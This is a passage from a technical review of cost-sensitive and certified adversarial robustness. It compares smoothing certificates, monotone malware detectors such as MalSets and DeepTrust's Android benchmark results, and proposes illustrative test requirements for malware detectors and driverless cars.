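The cost-sensitive version takes $p_B$ only from costly wrong classes. Suppose 70% of the noisy copies of a stop sign get the right label, 20% get "give way" and 2% get "speed limit", and only the last mistake is costly. With $\sigma=0.5$, the ordinary guarantee extends to a distance of 0.34, while the guarantee against the costly mistake extends to 0.64.

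With two classes, there is only one wrong answer for each input, so the two distances are the same. The new formula would therefore give no stronger guarantee for a malware detector that only sorts files into malicious and harmless, and any benefit would have to come from training.

On CIFAR-10, the new training method certified 92.4% of the relevant images against one chosen mistake at a distance of 0.5. The best method designed for overall robustness certified 58.0%, and the best method that only gave the sensitive class more weight in training certified 80.4%. When every mistake on one class counted as harmful, the new method certified 54.8%, the best overall-robustness method 27.3% and the best reweighting method 53.5%, so reweighting alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. In a comparison with Zhang and Evans's method at a distance of 0.25, the new method certified slightly more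 images (93.5% compared with 92.4%) and correctly classified more of all unaltered images (80.9% compared with 61.2%).

Xin and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, weighting a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It certified 34.4% of the sensitive cases, compared with 21.7% for the next best method. But even without an attack, it detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions, and a guarantee against small changes doesn't help patients whose lesions the classifier already misses.

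The guarantee also covers only changes much smaller than an attacker could make to a road sign. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a distance of 0.5 allows changing every value by about 0.009. Covering a black patch of five by five pixels with a white sticker changes the image by a distance of about 8.7, or 17 times the limit. Classifying many noisy copies of every camera frame may also take too long for a moving car.

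### Attacks on the cost calculation

Against a classifier that chooses the cheapest label, the costliest attack in the comparison by Hartnett and colleagues looks for an allowed change $\delta$ that makes even that label expensive:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{k}\;\sum_j C_{jk}\,p_j(x+\delta),$$

where $p_j$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$. Both sides depend on these probabilities, so the study tested what happened when each side calibrated them. A calibrated attack raised the average cost for an uncalibrated classifier from 3.50 to 4.16. Calibrating the classifier as well brought the cost down to 3.39.

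Calibration was not always the better defence. It increased the misclassification cost under an attack towards random wrong labels from 2.94 to 3.21, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 61.2% to 57.5%. The ranking of the attacks also changed when the attacker could use more computing steps on each image. A test that uses one attack at one strength could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong defence.

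### Malware scores that cannot fall

Malware authors can make large changes as long as the program still works, so Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define a guarantee by the kinds of change an attacker can make and not by their size. Suppose an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ using a given set of changes. A detector with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust to those changes if

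$$s(P)\ge\tau\;\Longrightarrow\;s(P')\ge\tau.$$

The guarantee is one-sided. Malware that the detector catches must stay caught, but a clean program may become a false alarm.

A detector can meet this condition by using only features that the attacker can increase but not reduce, together with a *monotone* classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. An attacker without the source code can easily add imported functions to a program but has trouble removing them, so the number of imported functions is a suitable feature. The proportion of a particular byte is unsuitable because the attacker can lower it by adding other bytes. If an attacker can swap one function for an equivalent, neither function's count is suitable alone, but the sum of the two counts is. Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector that meets the condition can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on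 suitably transformed features.

These detectors lose accuracy because nothing in a file can count as evidence that it is harmless. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%, and propose MalSets, a detector designed to avoid that loss. In a typical detector, each feature adds to or subtracts from a total. If the malicious parts of an app contribute 3 points and each harmless-looking addition subtracts half a point, ten additions bring the total to −2. MalSets instead converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position, so additions can't cancel what was already there. A monotone classifier then turns those values into a score.

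MalSets also takes the text of each feature as input, so it can use feature names that did not exist when it was trained. In the study's Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. None of five attack families evaded MalSets over 30 months of tests, and Herzog and colleagues report that it also matched the best detectors on unaltered apps.

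The first of those results follows from the design, since all the attacks only added content. The result on unaltered apps is more informative, because accuracy was the weakness of earlier monotone detectors. Attackers can also remove or obscure parts of an app, but the researchers left such attacks out of scope. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) suggests that this omission matters. Monotone classifiers had the strongest guarantees against insertions into malicious PDF files, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted attacks.

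Another approach, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), divides a file into chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If 80 of 100 chunks look malicious and an attacker overwrites 29 of them, the remaining 51 are still a majority. This protects against overwriting, which a monotone score may not, but an attacker who can append unlimited harmless content will eventually make harmless chunks the majority.

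### The Android benchmark

A guarantee covers only the changes its designers thought of, so buyers also need tests with real attacks. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* announced one such test in 2025. The first of its three tracks altered the list of features a detector receives, the second altered working apps, and the third measured how well detectors handled newer apps. In the first two tracks, resistance to attack counted only if the detector flagged no more than 1% of clean apps.

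Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), who won the first track, describe the benchmark and their entry in *DeepTrust*. They trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The attack tracks used 5,000 clean and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. In the first track the attacker knew which features the detector used, saw its scores and could query it without limit. The table gives the share of malware detected after the attacker changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features.

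| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 0.98% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 0.44% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.36% |
| SAdvNet | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% | 1.70% |

DREBIN is a simple linear classifier from 2014, and SecSVM is a version that spreads its reliance over more features. SAdvNet, one of the networks inside DeepTrust, detected the most malware both with no attack and after 25 changes, but it exceeded the cap on false alarms and so would not have qualified.

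DeepTrust won clearly, yet it still missed four out of five malicious apps after 100 changes. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because it raised 49 false alarms on the clean apps, one fewer than the cap allowed, while SecSVM raised 22. A fairer test would set every detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks, and an attacker can't easily tell which one made the decision, but an attack designed for this sequence could succeed more often.

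When the attacker altered real apps without knowing the model or its features, DeepTrust detected 77.7% of them, compared with 35.8% for the best official entrant. On the third track, DREBIN, which had collapsed under attack, handled ordinary change slightly better than DeepTrust, scoring 0.793 to 0.782 on a measure that combines F1 results over time.

The cap, like the 1% rate in the EMBER2024 results, is too loose for many products. Entrants also downloaded the data and ran the test code themselves. This is convenient for research, but a regulator or a large customer would need test files that vendors had never seen.

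### Two example requirements

A useful requirement must specify the harmful error and the attacker's options, and also limit the opposite error. The table gives an example for each application, with illustrative numbers.

| | Malware detector for office computers | Driverless car at up to 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful error | An altered malicious program runs | The car does not stop for a visible person in its path |
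| Allowed changes | Adding content, renaming, packing and swapping equivalent functions, with 20 attempts per program and only verdicts returned; the program must still work | Any clothing, printed pattern or carried object; darkness or rain; half the body hidden; one sensor out of action |
| Cap on the other error | Flags at most 0.1% of new clean files, and no widely used file | At most one unnecessary emergency stop per 100,000 miles |
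| Time limit | A verdict within 10 seconds, with the file locked until then | Braking starts while the car can still stop at 0.7 g |
| Test | At most 38 of 1,000 previously detected programs evade it; at most 79 false alarms on 96,000 recent clean files | No failures in 300 varied encounters on a track; no unnecessary emergency stops in 300,000 miles |

If the test cases are independent, passing the malware test would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such programs evade the detector and that the detector meets the cap on false alarms. The vendor would also have to report the detection rate for unaltered malware, because otherwise a detector that catches very little of it could pass.

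The list of allowed changes largely determines how hard the test is. DeepTrust caught 979 malicious apps in their original form. Only eight of them (0.8%) evaded it when the attacker altered working apps, but 45% did when the attacker could change any 25 features. The 0.8% rate would be well within the limit, but DeepTrust's false positive rate is far above the cap, and using a stricter threshold to lower it would catch less malware.

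The vendor should repeat the attack test with every new model and on recent malware. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that most attack tests assume the data stay the same. Routine retraining can also weaken a defence, as it did in McFadden and colleagues' tests.

The requirement for the car concerns braking rather than labels, since calling a pedestrian a bicycle does no harm if the car stops anyway. The time limit depends on the car's speed and how far ahead the person becomes visible. No existing certificate covers changes as large as a costume or a failed camera, so the evidence has to come from trials. Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, which is too high for a large fleet. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, many of which would have to be simulated.

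### Misjudged costs and weaker protection elsewhere

Zhang and Evans define cost as the potential harm to whoever deploys the model. A robotaxi company that followed this definition literally would count an injured pedestrian only as a liability, so its cost matrix should also include harm to people outside the company.

A zero in the cost matrix is also a strong assumption, because training then does not protect against that mistake. In Tempe, the "bicycle" label contributed to a wrong prediction of the woman's path, yet an engineer might have assigned no cost to confusing a pedestrian with a bicycle.

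The robust cost formula can distort the total even if each entry is right, because it adds up the costs of all the mistakes an attacker could cause in a given case. Suppose an attacker could make a pedestrian look like a car, a van or a lorry, each at a cost of 10. The formula gives a total of 30, although the attacker can cause only one of these mistakes at a time. If the developer merged the three classes into "vehicle", the total for the same weakness would be 10. Counting only the most costly mistake the attacker could cause in each case would avoid this.

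The matrix also leaves out how often attacks happen. Suppose a more robust detector cuts the share of altered malware that gets through from 10% to 5%, but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. In a million files, 1,000 of them malicious, it adds 1,998 false alarms. If every malicious file is altered, the detector prevents 50 misses and is worth using when a miss costs more than about 40 times as much as a false alarm. If only a tenth are altered, it prevents five misses, and the ratio has to exceed about 400. A company should repeat the calculation with several plausible attack rates and cost ratios. If the same detector comes out ahead each time, the company doesn't need more exact figures.

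Protecting one class can weaken others, though evidence on how much is limited. On a dataset of photographs in ten classes, Xin and colleagues found that giving one class more weight in a simple smoothing method raised its certified share from 64.6% to 73.3% but lowered overall accuracy from 80.3% to 74.6%. Their own method reached a certified share of 81.1% with an overall accuracy of 79.6%, so a better method can avoid most of the loss. Overall accuracy can still hide a loss in one class. If cyclists were one of ten equally sized classes and accuracy for them fell by five percentage points, the average would fall by only half a point. Developers should therefore set a minimum for each vulnerable group as well as for the average.

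One-sided guarantees have a similar weakness. If a detector's score can only rise when content is added, someone who inserts suspicious-looking code into a popular program's update could get the update blocked on every customer's computer, and the vendor could not offset that code by adding harmless content. Few criminals would profit from this, but McAfee's update showed how much damage one widespread false alarm can do. Approving well-known programs individually would reduce the risk if each approval applies to an exact version of the file, not just its name.
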